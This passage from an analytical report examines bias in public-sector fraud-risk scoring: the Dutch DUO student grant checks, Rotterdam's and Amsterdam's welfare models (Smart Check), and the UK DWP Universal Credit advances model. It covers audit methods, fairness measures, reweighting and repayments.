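The best figures on the disparity come from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that DUO commissioned to examine its checks. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, an article in the Rotterdam university publication Erasmus Magazine, reports the results. The rule rated students of non-European descent as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. Caseworkers then selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. Even among students rated low risk, those of non-European descent were 1.8 times as likely to be selected.

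Origin was not one of the three factors, but each was a proxy for it to some extent. Students of non-European descent were more often in vocational education. PwC also notes that, among children who have left home, those with Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live much closer to their parents, on average, than those without a migration background.

The score cannot explain the whole gap in visits. If caseworkers had selected the same fraction of files at each risk level, the disparity would probably have stayed much closer to two, and there would have been little or none within the low-risk group. Staff at DUO enlarged a disparity that an algorithm had introduced, whereas in the American child-protection experiment an algorithm appeared to reduce one that staff had introduced.

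*Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), says the research found no sign of deliberate bias by individual officials. Work instructions such as the exemption for student housing could also produce a disparity. The available evidence therefore points to accidental selective enforcement, although officials had received several warnings about it.

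### From early warnings to the lawyers' survey

According to PwC, the officials designing the system knew in February 2010, before it started, that it mainly selected vocational students whose surnames did not sound Dutch. A handover document that June recorded that abuse appeared more common among minorities, but a later version omitted the remark. In 2013 the minutes of DUO's team mentioned some prejudice in the inspectors' reports. DUO later made its enforcement less strict, but PwC found no attempt to correct the bias in the selection.

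Outsiders began to complain years later. Hofland reports in *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* that two lawyers told DUO of their suspicions in 2020 and 2021. A student with a Turkish background also filed a complaint in 2021, saying that inspectors had told his aunt they often saw fraud among people of her background. In June 2023 DUO claimed that it had never received such warnings. It had no digital record of objections and appeals that staff could easily have searched for a pattern.

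In 2022 the education minister asked DUO about its selection methods, after the government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority. DUO replied that it saw no sign of criteria derived from nationality, but that it could hardly judge its own unconscious bias and that a third party should investigate. PwC found no evidence that any third party investigated before journalists began looking into the subject.

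DUO did not record students' origin, so journalists from the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico and the news programme NOS op 3 approached 70 lawyers who had represented students. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* reports that 32 of the lawyers supplied information on 376 court cases and said that the student had a migrant background in 367 of them (98%).

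Lawyers who suspected discrimination may have been more likely to reply to the survey, and students who go to court are not a random sample of those whom DUO penalised. The lawyers also judged their clients' backgrounds themselves. But these weaknesses would have to distort the result greatly to produce 98% from an even-handed system, because later figures from Holstege and colleagues imply that only about a fifth of grant recipients in 2014 were of non-European descent. The survey could not show which step caused the imbalance, but it was enough for the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, to stop the risk-based selection in June 2023 and order an investigation.

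### Recovering students' origin

PwC had no data on individual students' origin either. It compared students from neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background with students from other neighbourhoods, a crude version of estimating ethnicity from an address. It then applied the 80% rule, which American government agencies have used since 1978. The rule divides the majority group's chance of selection by the minority group's chance, and a result below 80% counts as a sign of disproportionate harm. The manual selection failed this test most often and most clearly, while the automated score failed it only in some years.

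The neighbourhood method tends to understate a disparity because each neighbourhood contains students from both groups. Suppose DUO visits 6% of students of non-European descent and 1% of all others. It would then visit 3.5% of students in a neighbourhood where half are of non-European descent, and 1.5% in one where a tenth are. An auditor comparing the two neighbourhoods would find a ratio of 2.3, while the ratio between the groups is 6.

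In 2024 DUO obtained better data from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which holds the countries of birth of residents and their parents. The office combined these records with DUO's files for 2014, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2022. It counted a student as having a non-European background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. Algorithm Audit received only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and nothing on groups of fewer than ten students. This let it compare the groups at each step without learning any individual's origin.

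This analysis produced the ratios of 2, 6.2 and 1.8. The Ministerie van OCW cautioned that the results were not directly comparable with PwC's, but said the bias now looked stronger and seemed to extend to the home visits. The linked data still could not show whether inspectors had treated students fairly at the door or whether DUO's findings of abuse were correct.

### Why more visits produced more violations

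PwC found that students from neighbourhoods with many migrants were not disproportionately likely to lose their grant once visited. The extra visits to these students therefore led to roughly proportionate extra penalties.

The records are then misleading in the same way as the list of offenders from Eastside and Westside. If inspectors visit one group six times as often as another and the same share of visits end in a penalty, DUO records six times as many violations per student in the first group, even if both groups break the rule equally often.

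The share of visits that found abuse is uncertain. PwC reports that 69% of students selected for further investigation had not abused the grant, which leaves 31%. The ministry later counted about 10,000 students with a penalty among about 22,000 visited, or 45%. Whichever figure is right, some of the recorded violations were probably false, because DUO could penalise a student on plausibility alone. Each additional visit to an honest student therefore also put that student at risk of a wrongful penalty.

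### Did the targeting work?

The ministry argued that risk-based checks were about ten times as effective as random ones. According to Amnesty International, this claim rests on random samples that found abuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017, and on a targeted process with hit rates of 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. On these numbers, DUO was much better than chance at finding students whom it would then penalise.

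But the tenfold improvement does not justify the three-factor rule. According to the Ministerie van OCW, the random samples showed that age and level of education did not predict abuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. New students in higher education stopped receiving the grant in 2015, so DUO came to check mainly vocational students, for whom none of the three factors had proved useful. Much of the improvement probably came from caseworkers reading individual files, the step where the disparity grew most.

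The hit rates may also overstate abuse. Since June 2023, random checks have led DUO to withdraw the grant in only 0.54% of cases. Students can now send in more information after a visit, so the earlier procedure may have penalised people who could have explained their situation. But the low rate may have other explanations, because the population changed when students in higher education regained the grant in September 2023.

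### Searching for bias without data on origin

Few outside auditors can persuade a statistics office to combine its records with an agency's files. Holstege and colleagues tested a tool for auditors who lack such data. It searches for groups that a system treats differently, without using data on anyone's ethnicity. They had records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019, and applied the tool to the roughly 254,000 who had a risk rating from DUO's rule.

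The tool starts with all students in one cluster. It splits the cluster in which the outcome, here a high-risk rating, varies most into two, grouping students with similar education, age and distance from their parents. It keeps the split if both new clusters are large enough, then repeats the process until no suitable split remains.

The tool looks for differences, so it could find some by chance even in a fair system. To guard against this, the researchers built the clusters from 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%. They also made the statistical test stricter to allow for the number of clusters. The tool found three clusters among the 2014 students.

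| Typical students in the cluster | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated share of non-European descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

In 2019, far fewer students in higher education received the grant, and the tool found two clusters in that year's data. The rule rated 46% of the first cluster and 17% of the second as high risk. An estimated 36% of the first cluster and 14% of the second were of non-European descent.

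The clusters match the known disparity, but this was an easy test. The tool sorted students by the same three characteristics that the rule used to score them, so it was likely to find that vocational students living near their parents had high scores, which was already clear from the formula. The last column of the table came from Statistics Netherlands, and without it an auditor could only have guessed that the clusters differed in ethnic origin.

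Clusters also obscure the disparity, much as neighbourhoods do. If origin made no difference within a cluster, the table's figures would mean that the rule rated students of non-European descent as high risk about 1.5 times as often as everyone else. In the linked data, the ratio was about two, although the comparison was only with students of Dutch origin.

The tool examined only the automated rating, so it could not detect the larger gap that arose in manual selection. It also could not test whether the ratings were wrong, because DUO had recorded manual review outcomes for only 3,179 students. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination, and recommend it as a starting point for human experts. The tool would probably be more useful for a complex model, where people cannot tell from the formula which groups get high scores.

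### Apology and repayment

The government apologised on 1 March 2024 for what it called indirect discrimination. On 29 October a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit because the selection for the visit had been discriminatory. The court annulled DUO's decision because DUO had no other evidence.

The ministry expected other judges to agree. On 11 November it announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, which affected about 10,000 students. It set aside €61 million, with €47 million for the reversals and €14 million for carrying them out. Some of the money will go to students who did abuse the grant. The ministry called this undesirable, but the evidence against those students was also unlawful.

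That month, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful, and that the criteria had no objective justification, according to the Dutch technology news site Computable. Amnesty International objected that the authority had not fully tested each criterion against discrimination law, which left other agencies without a clear standard.

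Amnesty International also argues that the rule discriminated by social and economic position, because it automatically gave vocational students higher scores. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that type of education was too weakly linked to abuse to justify using it, but pointed out that the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover this characteristic.

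DUO began the repayments in September 2025. In Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter of 2 April, the government also accepted liability for the harm the penalties caused. It plans to offer €500 to students who had a visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to those who had both. Students with a penalty can ask for an individual assessment instead. This second scheme should cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and run until 2030.

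### How DUO selects students now

As of June 2026, DUO was still selecting students for checks at random, according to the progress report *Stand van de Uitvoering* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). It now announces home visits by letter. In a 2025 pilot, it asked randomly chosen students for a document such as a rental contract, and many sent one. DUO will make these requests permanent to reduce the number of home visits it needs. It aims to introduce the full new procedure during the 2026/27 academic year.

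The ministry also wants to return to risk-based selection and is developing a new model. In a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Ergin*, Ergin (2026) called for an outside test of the new approach for bias and discrimination before DUO introduces it. The ministry has promised an external review of the new procedure.

The model's developers lack clean data. DUO's old records reflect whom it chose to visit and how little proof it required, so a model trained on them could learn the same bias. Random checks avoid the bias in whom DUO visits, but they find very few violations. At the 0.54% rate, even the 4,000 home visits a year that DUO planned in 2023 would find only about 22. Testing a detailed risk model reliably would therefore take many years of checks.

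## Welfare fraud scoring in Amsterdam and Rotterdam

The Dutch cities of Amsterdam and Rotterdam used machine learning to choose welfare cases for investigation. Software derived the scoring rule from past cases, whereas officials at DUO devised theirs in a workshop. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored people already on welfare. Amsterdam built a system called Smart Check to score new applicants and took unusual care to make it fair. The city tried it for a few months in 2023, then abandoned it.

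### Rotterdam's risk score

The consulting firm Accenture built Rotterdam's first model, and the city took over development in 2018. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023). It combined 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions about a welfare recipient, into a score between 0 and 1. The questions drew on 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores.

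According to the Pulitzer Center, Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and the responsible alderman said neither the input nor the output contained bias. A parliamentary answer published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site, cited the auditors' assurance that the model used no protected characteristics such as nationality. But the model did use gender, which Dutch equal treatment law also protects.

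Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the list of inputs and finally the model from Rotterdam. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but sent charts of it in a web file whose source code turned out to contain the real records, without names or postcodes. The journalists could then score real people and altered copies of them. To isolate the effect of gender, they made everyone in one copy of the data a man and everyone in another a woman, and ran the model on both. It put the women in the high-risk group 1.25 times as often as the men. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor multiplied the number of people rated high risk by 2.2. When the journalists combined several characteristics, the model rated the profile of a migrant mother high risk more than five times as often as that of a single Dutch man.

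Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed only whether a person had a child, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the excess came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. The journalists did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could compare flag rates between groups but not error rates.

The training data did not represent the city's welfare recipients well. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 people (0.4%) were under 27, although about 7% of recipients were that young and age influenced the score more than any other input. The city's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the hit rate, about 31% of the people the model selected would have broken a rule, compared with 21% under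 random selection, which is a modest gain for such an intrusive system.

Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the high-risk group contained too many people of one gender, age group, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam says similar internal assessments later found bias that the city could not remove. It suspended the model in 2021, after the city's Court of Audit had also warned of biased outcomes.

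An outsider could have seen much of the problem from the list of inputs, without running the model. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) found that many inputs described a recipient's family and background, but few described conduct. In 2021 the city had marked gender and several language variables for removal, but it kept a woman's age at the birth of her first child, which is a proxy for gender.

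### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and decides whether to pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

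The Smart Check model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature, and sometimes for pairs of features, and adds them together, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It had only 15 features, among them the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application scoring above 0.56. According to the entry *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register, one official then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third, from another department, decided on the benefit.

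The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives. Its objections led the designers to drop age and some other variables, but the council still wanted the project stopped. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations that staff had judged "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. As with DUO's old records, a model could learn any bias in those judgements, and a test that used the same judgements would count some of the model's mistakes as successes.

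### What the four measures showed

Before using Smart Check on live cases, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four measures. The last row of the table is derived from the two above it.

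| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Implied base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |

Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation. Those who needed no investigation were therefore 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3% of all non-Dutch applicants, and staff had labelled the other 59.7% as worth investigating. The same calculation gives 47.0% for Dutch applicants. These figures describe the labelled data, not the city's applicants in general, and they count paperwork errors as well as fraud.

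The model appeared to treat non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures. It flagged them more often, and it wrongly flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants whose forms were in order, against 26% of Dutch ones. But its flags on non-Dutch applicants were correct more often (67%, against 60% for Dutch applicants), so someone who looked only at hit rates might conclude that the model flagged Dutch applicants on weaker evidence.

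The size of the disparity also depends on the measure, even for the same model and the same applicants. The ratio of the false positive shares is 1.29, which matches the city's finding that the model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often. The ratio of the false positive rates is 1.70.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose Amsterdam had rebuilt the model so that, in both groups, it flagged half of the investigation-worthy applicants, and a third of the people it flagged had nothing to investigate. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 597 are investigation-worthy. The model would correctly flag 299 of them and wrongly flag 149 of the other 403, or 37%. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, 470 are investigation-worthy. The model would correctly flag 235 of them and wrongly flag 118 of the other 530, or 22%. The false positive rate would therefore be much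 higher for non-Dutch applicants, even though the hit rate would be the same for both groups.

In general, if b is a group's base rate, h the hit rate and s the share of investigation-worthy cases the model finds, then:

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − h) / h × s

If h and s are the same for two groups and b is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags or flags nobody. A lottery doesn't avoid this conflict either. If Amsterdam had drawn 20% of each group at random, the flag rates and false positive rates would have been equal, but the hit rates would have been 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. The false positive shares would have been 8.1% and 10.6%, because a larger share of Dutch applicants needed no investigation.

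The city chose to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations harm applicants, and it wanted each group to bear that burden equally. It rejected the hit rate as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. Focusing on wrongful investigations was sensible, but equalising the false positive rate would have served that aim better. If the city had brought the false positive share to 14% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

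A better model can reduce bias on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A perfectly accurate model would close the gaps in the hit rate, the false positive rate and the false positive share, and would cut the gap in flag rates from 18 percentage points to 13. Equality on every measure is mathematically impossible when base rates differ and the model makes mistakes. Amsterdam had less room to improve several measures together because it tried to correct the model without giving it any new information about applicants.

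### Reweighting the training data

The original model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city corrected this by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training.

Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 were investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 were. In a common version of the method, each investigation-worthy case gets a weight of 50 / 40 = 1.25 if the applicant is Western and 50 / 60 = 0.83 if not. The weights are reversed for the other cases, with 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. After weighting, both groups are 50% investigation-worthy, so features that track nationality are less useful to the model in training. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions. The method uses nationality only during training,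 and the finished model can score an applicant without it.

On the earlier applications, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. The gap in hit rates grew substantially, as expected from the formula. The city did not try to correct other disparities, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse than before.

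Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could leave it unfair to migrant women, for example, and that correcting it for migrant women could miss those in certain neighbourhoods.

### The live pilot

The city judged the reweighted model fair enough to try on real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, says it began in April. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model.

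The bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also failed at its main task, which was to reduce the number of investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It increased the number, and the share hardly changed.

The city gives a more favourable account on its platform. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The platform gives no performance figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports worked from counts the city had supplied, so the Lighthouse account is better supported. Even so, the comparison with caseworkers is uncertain, because Lighthouse Reports says Smart Check had fully replaced the manual screening by then, while the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed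 the same applications alongside it.

The evidence on gender may be inconclusive. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. If the model treated both sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in seven. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be 195 women and 160 men, and the probability would be about one in 30. The three-month pilot was too short to distinguish a lasting bias against women from chance unless wrongful flags were very common.

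Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Tests that the city ran for outsiders

Most of these figures come from an arrangement between the city and the journalists. Amsterdam had released its code, documents and several versions of the model in response to a public records request in 2023. But European data protection law prevented it from sharing the records of individual applicants, which were needed to check the model's error rates. The journalists therefore wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes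 this as the first known arrangement of its kind.

The totals showed how many people the model had rightly and wrongly flagged, and rightly and wrongly passed over. The journalists received them for each stage of the project, and for the model before and after reweighting, broken down in eight ways, such as by gender, citizenship or parenthood. These totals revealed the disparity between parents and other applicants. The city confirmed that its own bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

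The main weakness is that the evidence comes from the operator under investigation. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have sent wrong or invented numbers, though the journalists saw no sign of this and the results largely agreed with internal city reports. Access to the model let them check how it scored an imaginary applicant, but not whether the city's data included every real applicant.

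Honest mistakes were a more practical concern. The city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets. A model usually does better on cases it was trained on, so including them in the test can make it look more accurate than it is. The new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, but they led to the same conclusions.

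Totals also limit what an auditor can test afterwards. Separate counts for women and for migrants do not show how the model treated migrant women, so testing de Zwart's objection would have required another request to the city. Every count also depended on city staff's judgments about which applications had deserved investigation, and an outsider would have needed to read the files to check those judgments.

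### Impossible to make fair, or badly calibrated?

De Zwart concludes that fairness cannot be engineered into such a system. Amsterdam had tested for bias, assessed the effect on human rights and consulted outsiders before going ahead. In his view, the idea was still fundamentally bad because officials cannot legitimately judge people's future conduct from data about the past.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the model needed about another year of testing and refinement. There is good evidence that he was right about the threshold for flagging applicants, which was a score of 0.56. More than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of a problem in data where half the cases had one, it would mean only about a 9% chance among applicants of whom 7%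 have a problem. An even chance would require a score of about 0.93. The true share of applicants with a problem may be above 7%, since caseworkers miss things, but a threshold of 0.56 was still almost certain to flag too many people.

Poor calibration can explain much of the pilot's disappointing performance. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did, and a similar share of them turned out to need investigation. If higher scores did indicate higher risk, a stricter threshold would have flagged fewer people, and a larger share of them would have needed investigation, which is what the city wanted.

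The threshold explains the bias less well. Lighthouse Reports considers the threshold easy to fix but the reversal harder to account for. Reweighting had balanced the errors among people who applied in 2021 and early 2022, and the 2023 applicants may have differed from them. Nobody tested whether a stricter threshold would have narrowed the new gaps or widened them. The city has to treat every year's applicants fairly, so a correction that fails on the next year's applicants is of little use to it.

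De Zwart is right that the city could never have checked every combination of characteristics. Dividing 1,600 applicants by gender, nationality, parenthood and two age bands gives 16 groups averaging 100 people. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, each group would contain only about ten mistakes, too few to reveal anything but a very large disparity. But the same objection applies to caseworkers. No selection method could meet Groot Wassink's condition of certainty, and even a lottery would fail some of the tests for bias.

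Amsterdam's decision to stop the pilot was reasonable because an operator that wants to score people should have to show that its model is fair and useful, and the city could show neither. The pilot does not prove that fair scoring is impossible, and another year of work might have produced a better model.

### The return to caseworkers

After ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to a manual process that was also uneven. Operators rarely test a manual process before replacing it, but the city had done so while developing Smart Check. It found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that returning to this process was also a decision, with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold an algorithm to a higher standard than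 caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

One answer is that a model applies the same fault to every application, while caseworkers differ from one another and can explain their decisions. But that is also a reason to examine caseworkers. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, describes a more promising plan. Staff would continue to check suspicious cases and also check randomly selected ones, to find out whether bias affects whom they choose. The random checks would also give the city an undistorted estimate of each group's base rate, which it lacked throughout the Smart Check project.

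## Universal Credit checks in the United Kingdom

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, and uses machine learning to look for fraud in one part of it. Unlike Amsterdam, which let journalists design tests of its model and ran them on real applications, DWP has decided for itself what to test and publish. Outsiders have learned about the system from state auditors, parliamentary questions and requests under freedom of information law, which lets anyone ask a public body for documents it holds.

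### The advances model

People who have just claimed Universal Credit can ask for an advance, a loan that covers their costs until the first regular payment. DWP used to require a face-to-face appointment before paying one. After it moved applications online, it received about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

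Part of DWP's response was a model that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. DWP describes the model in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public register of algorithms. DWP trained it on the outcomes of past requests, so it could have learned any bias in earlier decisions, as Amsterdam's model could. When the model rates a request as high risk, an employee reviews it and approves or declines the advance. The employee sees no score and is not told that the model flagged the request. DWP also sends staff some randomly chosen requests as a control group. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year.

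The public first learned of the model from the National Audit Office's audit of DWP's 2021–22 accounts, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. The office, which examines government spending for parliament, later found some evidence of bias involving older claimants, as UKAuthority reported, and warned that DWP had limited means of testing for other kinds of bias.

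### The analysis released under freedom of information law

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an 11-page fairness analysis that DWP had carried out in February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP tested for differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and found statistically significant disparities for all four, both in whom the model flagged and in what staff then decided.

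DWP blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities the model flagged more often, or whether it flagged disabled people more or less often than others. DWP had not tested for differences by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. It still reported "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" for these characteristics, because safeguards such as human review applied to everyone.

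Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* points out that DWP had given only its reassuring conclusion in an earlier annual report. The freedom of information request revealed that there were disparities behind that conclusion. But such a request can only produce documents that exist, so it could not make DWP test for racial disparities, and the redactions removed the size and direction of the disparities DWP had found.

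The release also gave parliament grounds to question DWP. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise government spending, concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP then agreed to publish its analyses, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Neil Couling, a senior official, promised the committee that analysts from outside the teams running the models would oversee the tests, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs*.

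### The disparities published in 2025

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published in July 2025, covers the year to March 2025 and compares each group with a reference group. In the table, a flag rate of 2.00 means that the model flagged the group twice as often as the reference group. The hit rate is the share of flags that DWP counts as correct, meaning that staff then refused the advance. The last column multiplies the other two to show how often a group's requests were flagged and then refused.

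| Group | Reference group | Flag rate | Hit rate | Flagged and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
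| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The figure for people aged 66 and over is extreme, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more troubling, because the model flagged them almost three times as often as the reference group, and those flags were correct much less often.

DWP considers a result good if the flag rate and the hit rate are both above 1 or both below 1. The model failed this standard for over-45s and non-UK nationals. DWP promised to retrain the model but still saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept it running.

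This standard is too lenient towards the model. The result for couples meets it because both figures are below 1. Suppose single people and couples make the same number of requests, and the model flags 100 from single people, of which staff refuse 20. It would then flag 83 from couples, of which staff would refuse only 4. The model would have wrongly flagged 80 single people and 79 couples, although it found five times as much fraud among the single people. If staff had refused 50 of the 100 instead, the wrongful flags would be 50 for single people and 73 for couples. An outsider can't tell which group is wrongly flagged more often without the actual hit rate, and the assessment gives only ratios.

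The hit rate was about the same for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals but, as in the housing example, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of one group. The share of non-UK nationals wrongly flagged was at least 2.27 times the share of UK nationals. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so some of the extra fraud in a group may come from people who do not belong to it. That may be true, but honest applicants who resemble those fraudsters can still be wrongly flagged.

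### Characteristics that DWP did not test

The 2025 assessment covered only one protected characteristic, age. Claimants don't have to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and religion, and DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the people concerned have given them. Fewer than 70% of those flagged by the model had answered. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

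The 70% rule has a sound purpose, because people who answer may differ from those who don't. But DWP could look for better data, as its Dutch counterpart did when the national statistics office linked student grant files to records of origin.

DWP also said in 2025 that nationality "is not a protected characteristic", although its 2024 analysis had treated it as one. The Equality Act 2010 does not list nationality separately, but section 9 defines race to include it. The gap between UK and non-UK nationals is therefore evidence about a protected characteristic, but it cannot show how the model treats British people of different ethnic origins.

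### Estimating what DWP withheld

In the register of algorithms, DWP withheld how often it uses the model, but the published ratios limit how many flags there can have been. The model cannot have flagged more than 100% of applicants aged 66 and over, so it flagged at most 1 / 49.24, or 2.0%, of those aged 35 to 44. For every other age group under 66, the limit is 5.7% or less. There are almost a million requests a year, so the model must have flagged fewer than 60,000 of them.

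Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, wrote in a letter to the committee that staff had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model in three years, or roughly 2,300 a year (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The model flagged at most 60,000 requests a year, so at least 4% of its flags were correct.

DWP claims that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection. It estimates that fraud and error cost at most £60 million, or 7.5%, of the £800 million it paid in advances in 2024–25. If the same share of requests was fraudulent, about 22% of the model's flags would have been correct, which is a rough upper estimate. On these assumptions, the model flagged between 8,000 and 58,000 legitimate requests a year. That range is too wide to judge whether the model is worthwhile, but the figures suggest that most of the people flagged had done nothing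 wrong.

DWP says its control sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk, the model's hit rate could be at most twice the sample's, not 2.9 times, because half the sample would share the model's hit rate. DWP probably means that it drew the same fraction of each kind, which would make the sample resemble requests in general.

Schofield put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years and credited DWP's controls as a whole with preventing much larger losses. DWP did not answer when journalists asked whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

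### Does human review correct the disparities?

DWP calls human review its ultimate safeguard. Computer Weekly noted that the 2024 analysis did not discuss automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion. Hiding the score and mixing in control cases should reduce this bias, and few of the other systems described so far had such precautions. But the protection weakens if nearly all the requests that staff receive are suspicious, because they will learn to treat any referral as a warning.

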